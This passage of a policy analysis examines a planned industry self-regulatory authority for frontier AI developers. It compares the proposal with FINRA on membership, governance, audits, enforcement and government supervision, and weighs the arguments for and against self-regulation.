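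The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors is the end of December. Some developers will therefore have chosen theirs before the authority can say who is qualified.

### What is still undecided

The companies haven't settled who can join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models reach the threshold. The first round would then leave out a company that can afford to build frontier models, as well as models that anyone can download and modify once they are released.

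The working group also disagrees about whether the authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the authority to run additional evaluations. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* treats CAISI's testing before release as one of the building blocks of a national system, so OpenAI at least has a reason to keep the two bodies from working against each other. If they reached different conclusions about the same model, a developer could cite the more favourable one.

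According to Asianet Newsable, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. All of them know the subject, but METR assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work. 李 reports that some of the people on the list had not been approached.

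Stan found that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out either. Google's June paper gives some idea of the checks one founder would accept. Professional audit firms would visit each developer once a year and assess whether it had followed its own published safety framework. They would review a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished the report. The report would then go confidentially to the regulatory organisation. Google wanted stricter audits once common standards existed.

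METR's team at Anthropic already has much wider access and more freedom to publish than Google's terms allow. If the authority adopted those terms as its standard, a developer could replace an embedded team with an annual review of documents and still claim full compliance. A common standard should therefore be a minimum that members can exceed.

### How does it compare with FINRA?

FINRA dates from 2007, but its main predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939 under a 1938 act of Congress. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body works and argues for a version covering frontier developers.

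| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | By law, nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public | Developers of frontier models, voluntarily at first | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; others undecided |
| Who votes | A board with 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
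| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| What is published | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records | Developers are encouraged to publish model cards | Undecided |
| How compliance is checked | FINRA's examiners | Tests of each model | Outside testers and auditors; possibly its own tests |
| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Undecided |
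| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | None announced |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |

The legal duty to join matters most because the sanctions depend on it. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to close. An AI developer that left the planned authority could keep training and selling models, and would lose only the benefits of membership, which nobody has specified. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from developers that comply with approved standards. That would give developers a strong reason to join, but it would again require the government's help.

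Expulsion would also be an awkward punishment for such a small body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can remove one without much effect on the rest. If the authority expelled one of its three founders, it would lose that company's money and its control over one of the developers it most wants to restrain. Fines, or a rule requiring it to publish every serious breach, would be more believable threats.

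Thomas thinks members would support enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one will gain from enforcing it. This seems plausible in a large industry, but three companies that have to work together for years might go easy on one another, each hoping for the same treatment in return.

FINRA's power to punish also has limits. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that Congress probably can't let a private body put a company out of business unless a government agency makes the final decision. A voluntary body could expel members under its own contract, but a developer whose model failed a test that its competitors had written would want to appeal to someone neutral.

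The SEC must approve FINRA's new rules, and it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones. Thomas argues that without this kind of pressure, a self-regulatory organisation does best for its members by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the government should keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The planned authority would have no equivalent oversight. Its rules would become stricter only if its members wanted that, or expected a law if they didn't act.

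### Does FINRA discipline its members?

FINRA can impose serious penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers, the largest penalty FINRA had imposed until then. Among other things, Robinhood had misled customers and suffered outages that kept them from trading. The fine was about 6 per cent of the company's revenue for the previous year.

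The record on individual brokers is more mixed. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the public records of nearly all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory penalty or a settled customer complaint. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

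The results show that many repeat offenders keep working as brokers despite compulsory membership and public records. They don't show that FINRA's discipline is useless, because nearly every broker has to be in the system and there is no similar group outside it for comparison. FINRA also deserves some credit for this evidence, since it maintains the database that made the study possible.

FINRA and its predecessor also missed some very large frauds. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades, and Madoff had held senior posts in the predecessor body. A review that FINRA's board commissioned in 2009 found that staff had received credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud. They had not fully investigated, partly because they doubted they had authority over the certificates of deposit he was selling. The SEC also missed both frauds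 for years, so government supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be caught promptly.

FINRA's record is worrying for anyone who wants to copy it for frontier AI. It works best on frequent, familiar violations, where examiners know what to look for and can compare thousands of firms. The worst dangers from AI would be rare and unfamiliar, and only a few companies could cause them.

### The case for starting without a supervisor

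Supporters of self-regulation value its speed. Hassabis wants the tests updated quarterly, which a federal agency would struggle to do if it had to consult the public on every change. A private body can simply change its rules, unless it needs a supervisor's approval, as FINRA needs the SEC's. The planned authority would be fast partly because it has no supervisor, but it could still be slow if every founder had to agree to each change.

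Expertise is probably the better argument. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which an industry-funded body could pay but Congress does not let civil servants earn. Critics can reply that most people with the right skills come from the companies the body would judge, and may hope to go back. Thomas proposes permanent staff who answer to the board, funded by a levy on providers of computing power so that no single developer controls the budget. He accepts that Congress could, in theory, give a government regulator the same freedom over pay and funding, but he doesn't expect it to.

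The remaining argument is that a private body can start now, while legislation is stalled. Its draft tests, trained staff and reporting system would be useful to any later regulator. FINRA's history offers some support. Investment bankers ran a voluntary association in the 1930s, and it became FINRA's predecessor after Congress gave such bodies legal powers. However, the SEC already existed and wanted to regulate the bankers, which gave them an incentive that AI developers currently lack.

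As a middle course, Thomas proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects the participants from antitrust liability. Developers would write the guidelines and CAISI would approve them. This could begin without a new law and would still give a government agency the final decision. But it would need the White House's support, and so far the administration has preferred to let the companies go first.

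### The case against it

Critics object that the founders would set the standards for everyone. According to 李, people in the industry told The Information that the authority could become a barrier to entry and keep developers of open models out of the discussions. Aidan Gomez of Cohere similarly complained about a cartel. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's June paper recommends rules and also helps decide "what counts as an AI problem".

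The founders could reply that every developer currently sets its own standard, so one that three rivals have to agree on would be an improvement. Hassabis's plan would also exempt small companies until they built a frontier model. Both points are fair, but neither answers Thomas's concern about who decides what counts as a frontier model. He notes that existing members would benefit from setting that threshold to suit themselves, so he would leave it to the government supervisor. Without a government supervisor, the founders would have to give the job to someone else they don't control.

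Outsiders might also have no vote. If only developers govern the authority, it will be a trade association, however many advisers it appoints. The founders could fix this without waiting for Congress by giving independent governors a majority, as FINRA does. Thomas sensibly suggests that a new independent governor should need the support of most industry governors and most of the independent ones. That would keep out both industry loyalists and people whom no developer would trust.

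But votes give independent governors less power when members can leave. If FINRA's independent governors outvote the brokers, the brokers still have to obey and pay their fees. A developer that disliked one of the planned authority's decisions could resign. The authority's independent governors would probably realise this and avoid decisions that might drive a founder out.

The last objection is that a private body would give politicians an excuse not to pass a law. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Private standards have kept governments from intervening in other industries. 李 quotes someone involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

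The White House, however, has asked for consensus. If officials meant it, an agreed standard would remove their stated reason for waiting, though they could equally decide that the problem had been solved. Other governments don't seem to have waited. Piper Alderman reports that Australia, which announced binding rules in November, also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform for serious misconduct.

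The founders could weaken the objection by writing two commitments into the authority's constitution. The authority would accept a government supervisor as soon as a law provides one, and it would close on a set date unless its independent governors vote to keep it. The companies would give up little by making these commitments if they do want federal oversight, as all three said in the summer.
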